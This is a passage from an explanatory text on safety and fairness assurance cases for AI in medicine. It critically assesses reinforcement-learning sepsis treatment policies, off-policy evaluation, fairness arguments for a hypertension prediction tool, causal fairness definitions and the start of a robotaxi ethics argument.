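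The team then counted how often each state followed each action in the records. Suppose patients in one state move either to a stable state worth 80 points or to a worse one worth −40. If 70% of those given dose A became stable, dose A is worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 40) = 43.6 points. The 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. If only 60% of those given dose B became stable, dose B is worth 31.7. The algorithm picks dose A, recalculates the value of every state under its new choices, and repeats until the choices stop changing. The team left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could choose only treatments with some precedent.

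On a separate set of 79,073 American admissions, the team estimated the policy's value at 84.5 points and the clinicians' at 56.9. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians.

### Estimating the results of treatments nobody gave

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy would perform from data collected under another. The AI Clinician's team used a form of *importance sampling*, which gives each patient a weight:

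w = ∏ₜ π₁(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π₀(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that clinicians choose the action the patient received at step t, given the patient's state, and π₁(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy chooses it. Each patient's weight is the product of the ratios π₁/π₀ over all the steps. The policy's estimated value is the average, over patients, of this weight times the patient's total reward.

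In an example with a single step, 1,000 patients have records that look identical. Clinicians gave a treatment to 2% of them, and the new policy would give it to everyone. Each of the 20 treated patients gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the other 980 get a weight of zero. If 18 of the 20 survived, estimated survival under the new policy is 50 × 18/1,000, or 90%.

This estimate needs enough *overlap*, meaning that clinicians must have chosen the policy's actions reasonably often in the same states. With weights of 50, the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, and one more death among the 20 patients would cut the estimate to 85%.

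The estimate also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders, as do many causal definitions of fairness. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients are robust, with a 90% chance of survival, and 200 are frail, with a 40% chance. The treatment has no effect. The records don't show frailty, but doctors can see it and treat only robust patients. Eighteen of the 20 then survive, as before, and the estimate is again 90%, but only 80% would survive if everyone received the treatment. The treatment therefore appears to save 100 lives per 1,000 patients. More records of the same kind would narrow the interval around this estimate but wouldn't correct the error.

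Overlap gets much worse over many steps. If clinicians chose the policy's preferred action half the time at each of the 18 steps in 72 hours, about one patient in 262,000 would have received it every time. The team softened its policy to take the preferred action 99% of the time and share the remaining 1% among the 24 others. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but a patient's weight is multiplied by only 0.0008 at any step where they received a non-preferred action that clinicians chose half the time.

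The team also divided by the total of the weights, which makes the estimate steadier, but a few patients can still dominate it. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², measures the extent of this problem. With 100 patients of weight 1 and one of weight 2,500 (two steps at 2% each), it is 1.08, so the estimate is about as precise as one based on a single patient.

The published values suggest that something like this happened. After discounting, the survival of a patient followed for all 18 steps is worth about 84 points, so an average of 84.5 implies very few deaths. Survival after a shorter stay is worth somewhat more, but even without discounting, an average of 84.5 implies that 92% of patients would survive and 8% would die, half the 16% who died in hospital. Better dosing might conceivably achieve that, but a few heavily weighted survivors are a more likely explanation.

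### Turning a hazard into training changes

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) starts from what could go wrong at the bedside. It uses a related policy, a neural network adapted from a 2017 design, which also chooses among 25 actions and was trained on MIMIC-III. In the planned workflow, a doctor writes down doses before seeing the model's recommendation, then makes the final decision.

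Safety engineers, machine learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant went through this workflow with guidewords such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". They identified six hazards for vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a late dose and a sudden change of dose. The paper concentrates on sudden changes of dose. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sharp cut in the dose can make blood pressure collapse and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

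The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose, ranging from a kinked line to a doctor who trusts the software too much. This list is a qualitative causal model of the failure. Five of the causes lay in how developers built the AI model, and the team turned each into a requirement on its inputs, reward, cost function, tuning or choice of patients. These five requirements came under a general one that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

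To test this, the team counted a change in vasopressor dose of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive steps as hazardous. The five dose levels have medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, and doctors usually regard anything above 0.5 as high. Of 2,160 test patients, 60 (3%) had at least one hazardous change under their clinicians, compared with 756 (35%) under the original policy.

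Jia and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. They added an input, the change relative to the previous vasopressor dose, because the original policy considered only the patient's current state. (They had already dropped an input that counted time steps.) They also added the last term of this loss:

L(θ) = E[(target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁·max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − Q_thresh, 0) + λ₂·max(|dose change| − 0.75, 0).

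Q(s, a; θ) is the future reward that the network, with parameters θ, estimates for action a in state s. The first term trains this estimate to match the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. The second discourages extreme estimates, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties. A jump from 0 to 0.786 exceeds the limit of 0.75 by 0.036 and adds 0.036λ₂ to the loss, while a change within the limit adds nothing.

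*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) had already reported how often each policy used vasopressors and estimated each policy's value. Survival scored +15 and death −15, with smaller intermediate rewards.

| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a change above 0.75 | 3% | 35% | 8% |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
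| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

### What the dose test supports

The modified policy made sudden changes for 170 patients, 77.5% fewer than the original. This is strong evidence that it recommends this particular hazard less often on past cases. It is unclear whether 8% is "close to" the clinicians' 3%, since it is nearly three times as many patients and the requirement gives no number. A simple check outside the model could withhold every jump above 0.75, but it would occasionally withhold one that a patient needs. A hospital that must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would have to explain why it had not added such a check.

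The limit is lenient. It allows a jump from the second-lowest dose to the highest, a change of 0.746, although this would hardly be safer for the patient than a jump from zero. The records also keep only the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step, so a gradual increase over an hour looks the same as a sudden one.

A policy can also avoid sudden dose changes by recommending less vasopressor, and the modified policy did recommend less. A policy that never recommended any would score perfectly on this test but create the first hazard on the team's list. The team would have to test the modified policy against the other five hazards before concluding that it was safer overall.

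The added input, rather than the new penalty, may have produced most of the improvement. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. The penalty depends on the recommended dose, which is the one with the highest Q, and a tiny adjustment usually doesn't change which dose that is. The penalty as written then stays constant and doesn't guide the training. The team's code may deal with this, but the papers report no test of either change alone. The count of 170 patients stands either way, but a safety case that credits the penalty needs a test of each change alone.

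None of this shows that more patients would survive under the policy. The test used records of patients whose doses clinicians had chosen, and a patient given the policy's first dose might have been in a different condition by the time of the second decision.

The value estimate has the opposite gap, because it averages over patients and can hide deaths caused by sudden dose changes. Jia and colleagues obtained it by fitting a model of how patients move between states and calculating the reward each policy would earn. It ranked the original policy first, even though that policy made sudden changes in 35% of patients. Even a perfect estimate of average survival could have done the same. If better average dosing saved 30 patients in 1,000 and sudden changes killed 10, the estimate would correctly show 20 lives saved, but not that 10 deaths were avoidable. Clinicians also rarely made such changes,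 so overlap between their decisions and the policy's is poorest here, and the records are least informative about this hazard.

The AI Clinician's team had also supported its policy with the finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Jia and colleagues found this pattern for their original policy and took it as a sign that the policy was effective. They then found it for their modified policy too, although the two recommend very different amounts of vasopressor. A plausible reason is that mildly ill patients need no vasopressor, receive none and mostly survive, so any policy that recommends none for them will match their treatment and appear to do well.

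### Putting both kinds of evidence in one argument

Jia and colleagues present a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis "is controlled". For sudden changes in vasopressor dose, the argument relies on six barriers: clinicians and their training, the infusion pump, the model's design, its evaluation, the selection of patients' data, and interpretability. They leave the claims about fluids and the other vasopressor hazards open.

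The evidence for the last barrier is a feature ranking from a simpler model trained to imitate the policy. A score for organ failure ranked first, which is clinically sensible. But the simpler model imitated only whether the policy recommended any vasopressor, not how much. The ranking therefore can't help a doctor notice a sudden change in dose, which is the hazard this barrier is supposed to control.

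The safety case makes no claim that patients survive more often. A hospital would need one, since a policy with no benefit does not justify even a small risk. Habli and colleagues use sepsis treatment to illustrate why engineers should reason about clinical risks and training penalties together and in a traceable way. A combined argument might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
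|---|---|---|
| Patients survive at least as often when doctors see the advice | Value estimates from past records | Unrecorded reasons for treatment, poor overlap, or doctors who ignore good advice |
| The policy rarely recommends a sudden dose change | Changes above 0.75 in 8% of test patients | A limit that lets large changes through |
| The policy avoids other dangerous doses | None yet for this policy | Any untested hazard |
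| Doctors stop dangerous advice that remains | Simulation | Doctors who are less alert on a real ward |

Each claim needs its own support. A higher value estimate can't make up for a failure on the second line, and a policy that never makes sudden dose changes could still be worse than current care. The first two lines also rely on the same database, so an error in how vasopressor doses are recorded could undermine both.

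### Safety tests of the AI Clinician itself

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. Clinical experts defined four situations in which a decision would be unsafe, and the team counted how often clinicians had made such decisions.

| Situation | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
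| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Across 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079. The team then retrained the policy, deducting 30 points for each unsafe decision. The retrained policy recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

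Festor and colleagues put their 30-point penalty in the reward, whereas Jia's team put its penalty in the loss, so Festor's algorithm weighs the penalty directly against survival. If survival and death still count for +100 and −100, a difference of 200 points, the penalty is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival. Ignoring discounting, the retrained policy would still choose an "unsafe" action if it estimated that the action would raise the chance of survival by more than that. Festor and colleagues chose the figure of 30 by trial and error. Clinicians should have to justify it, because it determines how large an uncertain benefit must be to outweigh a recognised danger.

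Confounding affects this safety evidence too. Nearly three-quarters of the clinicians' unsafe decisions were cases of untreated low blood pressure. These patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, a sign of adequate circulation, so doctors may have tolerated the low pressure deliberately. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that their data probably include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. If doctors had good reasons for leaving low blood pressure untreated in one in ten cases, 1,563 decisions would be justified, more than the gap of 1,410 unsafe decisions between the clinicians and the original AI Clinician. Some of the AI's recommendations might be justified for the same reasons, so either could turn out to be safer.

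The team concludes that it improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The performance claim relies on estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. On the ±100 scale, these would mean that almost nobody dies under the original policy and that half of all patients die under clinicians. In the original study, 19% of the MIMIC-III patients died within 90 days. The values are not believable as survival rates, so they are poor evidence that the penalty reduced performance only slightly.

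The four situations also concern one decision at a time, so they can't reveal a sudden change between two doses. Jia's team tested for sudden changes, but on a different policy, so combining the two results would overstate the safety evidence for either policy.

### Doctors as a safeguard

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each assessed six simulated patients in a mock ward, with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses, saw recommendations that the researchers had invented, and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out each one.

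The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. This is useful evidence that doctors can act as a barrier to unsafe advice, but the unsafe doses were extreme and made up a third of all recommendations. The doctors also knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. Doctors who had seen hundreds of sensible recommendations in a row might check the next one less carefully.

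The survival claim rests on a value estimate that assumes doctors always follow the policy. If they reject 29% of its good advice, the hospital gets the effect of a different mixture of human and machine decisions, which has not been evaluated.

### A newer policy and the missing trial

Later work by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning for a narrower decision: when patients already on norepinephrine should start a second vasopressor, vasopressin. The study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients. According to *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025) from ESICM, the European intensive care society, the model was trained on 3,608 of them in California and validated on the rest.

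According to a summary by Lesnick, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas 31% received it. Patients treated as the model advised had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81. If mortality were otherwise 30%, that would lower it to about 26%.

A single yes-or-no decision gives better overlap than 25 combinations of doses. Still, at least 56% of patients did not get the vasopressin that the model recommended, and their outcomes with it are unknown. The adjustment covers only the patient differences that the researchers measured. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this model's timing, so they don't refute the estimate, but they are a reason to want a trial before believing it. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in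 CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The OVISS team plans to try the model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

Progress towards a trial of the AI Clinician has been slow. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two NHS trusts that began with "shadow mode", in which the system runs on patients' data but the doctors on duty don't see its advice. A follow-up would run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. MedPath lists the follow-up's outcome measures, including whether doctors agree with the suggested dose and whether they would intervene to stop it. Neither study appears to have published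 results, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* still listed the follow-up as "not yet enrolling" in early 2026.

The follow-up study tests only whether the system is workable, and its investigators expect to enrol 64 doctors and patients in total. They plan a large randomised trial afterwards. Such a trial would need about 2,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 17%. Randomisation would deal with the confounding that analysis of old records cannot rule out. The investigators would still have to count sudden dose changes separately, because a trial that measured only deaths could find a benefit and miss this hazard.

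## A fairness argument for predicting high blood pressure in people with diabetes

Even if a trial found that fewer patients died under the AI Clinician, the result would be an average, and most of the benefit might go to one group. Fairness therefore needs a separate argument. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) outline one for a tool that would help clinicians judge which patients with type 2 diabetes are likely to develop *hypertension* (high blood pressure). They criticise AI fairness researchers for tending to reduce fairness to a statistic about the people who receive predictions, and to check it only when the model is nearly ready for use.

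### A real model and an illustrative argument

Researchers at the University of York trained the model on Connected Bradford, a collection of health records from a city in northern England. They selected 42,000 of the 476,000 records of patients with type 2 diabetes and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often, such as body mass index (BMI) and blood cell counts. They replaced missing measurements with the average from other patients, then trained four kinds of model and combined their predictions. The combined model would classify a patient's risk of high blood pressure as high or low for roughly the six months until the next check-up. In 2024 it was still a research project.

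The argument is only an illustration. Its top claim, C1, is that the tool is fair. A diagram shows claims C2 to C7 and four items of evidence beneath C1, but these claims are placeholders with no wording or assigned project stage. Kaas and colleagues give two examples of such claims: that the tool does not discriminate against patients and, one level down, that it does not discriminate against marginalised sub-groups of patients.

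The substance is in a map of 12 project stages. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) includes the same map with questions for each stage. The table below restates those questions as claims and adds the evidence requested in the two publications.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Project planning | A suitably diverse team planned the project | Records of who took part and what they discussed |
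| Problem formulation | The tool is a suitable response to the problem | Views of patients and clinicians, including on harms such as loss of skill |
| Data extraction | The team verified where the data came from | Checks on source and quality |
| Data analysis | The team found and reduced biases in the data | Analysis of over-represented and missing groups |
| Preprocessing | The right people cleaned the data in a suitable way | Clinicians' input, and reasons for the method of filling gaps |
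| Model selection and training | The model and its training suit the purpose | Reasons other than an algorithm's popularity |
| Testing | The measures and benchmarks are suitable | Reasons for choosing them, and the results |
| Documentation | The people who need to understand the model can do so | Plain-language documents, and reasons for the explanation method |
| Implementation | The tool fits existing clinical practice | Clinicians' input on their workflow |
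| User training | Clinicians know what their role is | Clear rules, for instance on disagreeing with the tool |
| Monitoring | A suitable person watches the tool in use | Continuing fairness results, and proof that this person can do the job |
| Updating | Suitable limits trigger an update or withdrawal | The limits, and a qualified person or team able to act on them |

The project could support only a few of these rows. A clinician checked that the chosen inputs matched what doctors look at. The team picked its algorithms because they are common in diabetes research, and its metrics because they were the defaults in a software package. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that both choices still need justification.

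The default metrics were accuracy and *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far a model's agreement with the true outcomes exceeds chance:

κ = (accuracy − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

A model that called every patient low-risk would have a kappa of 0, even if its accuracy were high. But kappa, like accuracy, doesn't compare groups. Burr and colleagues give an example with 100 patients, 98 from one group and two from another. A model that is right about the 98 and wrong about the two is 98% accurate overall and 0% accurate for the second group. Neither publication reports the hypertension model's accuracy, overall or by group, so nobody can yet judge the top claim.

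The team kept only 9% of the diabetes records, and Kaas and colleagues do not explain how it selected them. If the team favoured complete records, it would have left out many people who rarely see a doctor. That would weaken any claim that the tool is fair to them, even if it performed well on the patients who remained.

### From ethical assurance to a tool and templates

This argument uses *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance* (TEA), which grew out of Burr and Leslie's proposal to extend safety cases to goals such as fairness and explainability. In their version, a team first reflects on which ethical goals matter for its project and what could threaten them. It then acts on those goals at each stage of the project, and finally justifies its claims with the evidence from those actions. A team that starts early can still collect different data or abandon the project, while a team that starts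 after training can do little more than adjust the model.

Burr and Leslie also borrow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's idea of a *warrant*, the assumption that connects evidence to a claim. For example, a team might claim that a model is fair because they trained it under a fairness constraint, and cite the training results as evidence. The warrant is that this constraint was the right one. In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting nearly equalised one metric, but a claim of fairness also needed a warrant for preferring that metric to the ones that got worse.

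Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the University of York then built an open-source tool for drawing such arguments. Teams have since used TEA for other goals. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies it to a digital twin (a computer replica) of en route airspace over the UK.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* adds two argument patterns, both written for digital mental health services. The fairness pattern has four branches:

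- **Bias mitigation** covers how the team looked for biases and what it did about them.
- **Non-exclusion** covers whether some people end up with an inferior service, for instance because they cannot use the technology.
- **Non-discrimination** covers protected groups and other disadvantaged people, and requires reasons for any statistical measure of fairness.
- **Equitable impact** covers whether the service benefits the people who most need help, and whether the benefit lasts.

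The explainability pattern separates explanations of how a team built and governed a system from explanations of a particular decision. It then covers accountability, project governance, informed decision-making and lasting impact. One of its claims is about whether users can challenge an outcome as well as have it explained.

Neither pattern specifies what evidence to use. The institute argues that suitable evidence depends on the context and that many relevant standards do not exist yet. That is reasonable, but one team could then complete the non-discrimination branch with error rates for every group and another with a policy document.

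Burr and colleagues show how this can happen in a second case, a research tool that maps scar tissue in the heart from scans. The developers wrote six claims under four headings similar to those in the pattern. They support the claim of non-discrimination partly by noting that 42% of their input data came from women. A balanced dataset makes equal accuracy more likely but doesn't demonstrate it, and the developers acknowledge they lack varied data for testing. They also admit they have no evidence yet for their claim that the tool's images help patients take part in decisions.

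### How affected people shape the claims

The Turing patterns came partly from workshops, where participants with experience of digital mental health services raised two points that engineers working from a list of error rates would probably have missed. They wanted to know who had funded a product, so the explainability pattern includes a statement of funding and conflicts of interest. They also pointed out that people differ on what counts as a good mental health outcome, so a developer who chose one definition of recovery for everyone could build a service that helped only the users who shared it.

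Each pattern has a place to record the stakeholders, and the Alan Turing Institute says that teams cannot complete a pattern without involving them. For the hypertension tool, this means involving clinicians as well as patients. A clinician may be blamed for overruling the tool if the patient then has a stroke, or for following the tool's bad advice. Kaas and colleagues therefore treat the division of responsibility as a question of fairness. They would also require a justification, such as extra pay or fewer other duties, for asking clinicians to monitor the tool.

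However, they report no outside involvement in building the model except a clinician's. They describe no patient who helped to choose the outcome, the inputs or the measures of fairness. The evidence they suggest for diversity, such as meeting logs, is also weak, because patients can attend meetings without having any influence. It would be better evidence if the team had added or changed a claim in the argument after a patient objected. The principles-based approach, which researchers have applied to a robotaxi service, gives such objections a more direct role.

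### Why the predicted outcome needs its own claim

A well-known American case shows what can go wrong when nobody examines what a model predicts. Hospitals used a commercial risk score to choose patients for programmes that offered extra nursing and appointments. The programmes were for people with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm's score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were sicker at the same score because their care cost about $1,800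 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. That version reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%.

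Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies a fairness-testing tool, distinguishes a concept that can't be observed directly from the way it is measured. Here the concept was health need, measured by cost. A fairness test that compared predictions with actual costs would have revealed few problems. The argument needed a separate claim that cost represented need equally well for both groups, and counts of chronic conditions would have refuted that claim.

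The hypertension tool could have the same problem. Suppose 200 patients in each of two groups of 1,000 develop high blood pressure. If the first group sees doctors more often, its records might show 180 diagnoses, while the second group's show only 120. A model trained on those records could predict an average risk of 18% for the first group and 12% for the second. It would look calibrated against the records, even though the true risk is 20% in both groups. Researchers could check for this by measuring blood pressure in a random sample from each group, including people who had not made an appointment.

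No question on the 12-stage map is directly about the predicted outcome. The closest is whether the proposed solution is appropriate, which a team could answer without considering how doctors record diagnoses. Burr and Leslie had earlier been more explicit, asking whether being taken into care within six months of a visit from social services is a reasonable measure of a child having been "at risk". The fairness argument should separately address whether the predicted outcome is a reasonable measure of what it stands for.

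Regulators can also focus on the wrong tools. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava, 2025) discusses an American rule on patient-care decision tools, which healthcare organisations had to comply with by 1 May 2025. The rule requires regular audits of tools that use protected attributes directly, on the assumption that these are the most likely to discriminate, but the cost score did not use race as an input.

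### Causal definitions of fairness

Causal definitions of fairness concern how group membership comes to affect a prediction. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Write Ŷ for the prediction, A for group membership and X for the other facts on record. The condition is

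P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. The subscript A←a′ means that we imagine changing the person's group to a′, along with everything that this change would have caused.

To apply the definition, researchers draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and write an equation for each effect. They use a person's record to infer background factors that do not depend on the person's group. They then switch the group in the equations, recalculate everything it affects, and run the model again. As in Amsterdam, leaving group membership out of the model's inputs isn't enough to ensure fairness.

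For example, being in a disadvantaged group could affect BMI, one of the hypertension model's inputs, in two ways. Poverty can change people's diet and surroundings, and so their actual BMI. Language barriers or trouble getting appointments can leave their BMI unrecorded, in which case the model receives the average instead.

Suppose that the average BMI is 30, and that the model predicts a 20% risk at this value and adds one percentage point for each unit above it. A patient from the disadvantaged group has an unrecorded BMI of 32, so the model uses the average and predicts 20%. If he had belonged to the other group, better living conditions would have given him a BMI of 30, a nurse would have recorded it, and the model would still have predicted 20%. The model is therefore counterfactually fair to him, but only because the effects of the two pathways cancel out. It still understates his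 risk by two percentage points.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) deals with such cases by requiring only that the prediction stay the same when we switch the *unacceptable* pathways. If we switch the recording pathway alone, the model receives the patient's true BMI of 32 and predicts 22% instead of 20%, so the test now detects the problem.

The pathway through living conditions is harder to classify. The poverty behind it may be unjust, but it does raise the patient's risk. The tool is meant to find patients who need treatment, and removing this pathway's effect would make it miss some of them. If an insurer used the same prediction to set prices, the case for calling the pathway unacceptable would be much stronger, because patients would pay more for being disadvantaged. The data cannot show which pathways are acceptable, so the fairness argument needs a separate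 claim about this, and patients should help to decide it.

The same BMI may also indicate different levels of risk in different ethnic groups. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, uses lower BMI thresholds for people from South Asian and several other backgrounds because their health risks rise at lower values. A model that ignored ethnicity could therefore underestimate these patients' risk.

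### Objections to causal fairness

**Nobody can fully test the causal graph.** Data can rule out some graphs, such as one implying that BMI is recorded equally often in both groups at any one clinic, which the records can contradict. But different causal accounts can fit the same data perfectly. Suppose half the people in each group have a high BMI and the model flags exactly those people. The records would be identical whether everyone would have had the same BMI had they belonged to the other group, or everyone with a high BMI would have had a low one and the reverse. In the first case, no prediction would change, so the model would be counterfactually fair to everybody. In the second, every prediction would change, so it would be counterfactually fair to nobody.

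This objection is serious for any claim that a model is counterfactually fair to individuals, but less so when a team uses the graph to list suspected problems. For example, an arrow from language barriers to missing BMI values gives the team something to investigate. In an assurance case, the team should present the graph as an assumption and report how the conclusions change under other plausible graphs.

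**Race and sex may not be causes that anyone could change.** The statistician Paul Holland popularised the slogan "no causation without manipulation" in 1986. On this view, an effect is well defined only if we can describe an intervention that would produce it, and nobody can change a patient's ethnicity while leaving the rest of the person intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper problem in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*. They argue that many of the social facts that causal graphs treat as effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social category. If so, we misunderstand what sex is when we ask how a woman's record would look if we changed her sex and traced the effects.

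Defenders can reply that some narrower interventions are possible. Researchers can change the name on a job application and measure how employers respond. A hospital can provide interpreters or measure every patient's BMI, then see whether the gap in predictions shrinks. This tests a remedy without requiring anyone to imagine a patient of a different ethnicity. It does not estimate the total effect of ethnicity, but the hypertension argument doesn't depend on that estimate.

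### Collecting evidence as a system changes

In *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025) propose a way to keep the evidence for a fairness argument current. First, developers and other stakeholders agree on the goal and the claims. Then software gathers test results and links them to documents that many teams already keep, such as *model cards*, which describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. They call evidence "justified" when it is documented and rests on measurable and reproducible results.

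Their example is FinBERT, a language model that labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors can use such labels to decide where to put money, so a model that understood news from richer countries better could divert investment from poorer ones. The researchers tested FinBERT on a dataset of Indian financial news with 8,987 items in each category. It labelled 57% of them correctly, compared with 88% in its original evaluation and the 33% expected from guessing. They also applied three group fairness metrics and found no significant difference.

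The second result is only weakly reassuring, because the metrics compared groups within the tests, while the worrying gap was between the Indian dataset and the one used in the original evaluation. Unfamiliar Indian terms might explain that gap, but so might different labelling rules or harder examples. The paper doesn't give the values of the fairness metrics or the sizes of the groups, so readers can't tell how large a difference the tests could have missed.

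One item also casts doubt on the dataset. It reports a 97% collapse in new car registrations during a lockdown that began on 23 March, and is evidently about Britain. FinBERT classified this news as positive with 100% confidence. The classification did not change when the researchers replaced "Europe" with other regions, but it became negative when they removed a sentence containing a large sales figure. They concluded that the error was a reliability problem, not a fairness problem. This is a good use of an explanation method because they changed the input and checked the result, although one example is weak evidence about the model in general.

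Sabuncuoglu and colleagues have shown that a team can record such findings in a consistent format and attach them to an argument. They haven't shown that FinBERT is fair or tested whether the method leads to fairer systems. Automatic collection also works much better for error rates than for the hypertension argument's claims about participation, because software can confirm that a consultation report exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether the team listened to the people it consulted.

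### Deriving ethical requirements with E-LENS

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) draws more on safety engineering. It combines users' ethical requirements, evidence that a system meets them, and validation by ethics experts or regulators. Zhou and Chen derive the requirements by adapting *System Theoretic Process Analysis*, a method that traces accidents to unsafe actions within a system of controls.

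Their worked example concerns explanations. The loss to avoid is that people can no longer get an understandable reason for an output. One hazard is that the explanation is wrong, and possible causes include an unsuitable explanation method or bad settings. This leads to a constraint that the system must not give wrong explanations, and then to four requirements. The system must:

1. display explanations beside its outputs
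2. display how *faithful* they are, meaning how well they reflect what the model relies on
3. confirm that the data used to measure faithfulness resemble real inputs
4. document the methods.

Unlike the hypertension map, the chain makes it easy to see why each requirement exists. But the four requirements at the end of the chain set no minimum faithfulness score, so a system could display a score of almost zero, give wrong explanations and still meet all of them. The wildfire team's requirements did include numerical limits that a model could fail.

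Zhou and Chen also built a web platform and applied it to a system that shortlists job applicants. The supplier answers questions about transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy, and provides data for automated tests. An ethics validator marks each answer as satisfactory or sends it back, and a regulator can do the same. The platform then produces a report. The paper shows that the platform can run, but it doesn't support the claim that the platform is effective, because it gives no test results for the shortlisting system and no example of a problem that the process found or corrected.

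The list of stakeholders also has no separate group for the people a decision is about. Zhou and Chen name seven groups, including suppliers, regulators, validators and "AI users", whom they define as people who rely on the system to inform their decisions. In recruitment, the AI user is the employer. Job applicants could count only as members of the general public, who may read the finished case but are left out of the model of stakeholders' goals that the analysis starts from. A rejected applicant might want a person to review the decision, but the analysis would include that requirement only if someone else thought of it.

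## An ethics argument for a city robotaxi service

The principles-based ethics assurance (PRAISE) argument pattern starts from everyone a system affects, whereas E-LENS left rejected job applicants out of its model of stakeholders' goals. Porter and colleagues explain PRAISE through a hypothetical robotaxi service, in which driverless cars carry passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within a five-mile-wide area. Habli and colleagues use the pattern as the ethics part of their broader BIG argument for AI safety.

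### What counts as a reasonable objection

The top claim is that using the robotaxis for this purpose, in this area, will be ethically acceptable, meaning that the people affected could not reasonably reject it. The claim covers only reasonable objections because anyone can object to anything. A resident whose street becomes more dangerous may have a reasonable objection, but a rival firm that only wants the whole market for itself does not.

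The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who imagined people looking for terms that others with the same aim could not reject. John Rawls proposed instead that people choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their position in society will be. Porter and colleagues prefer Scanlon's version because a real committee can more easily hold its members to a shared aim than make them forget who they are.

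Four arguments support the claim, each based on a principle from medical ethics, and a fifth argument, about transparency, supports the other four.

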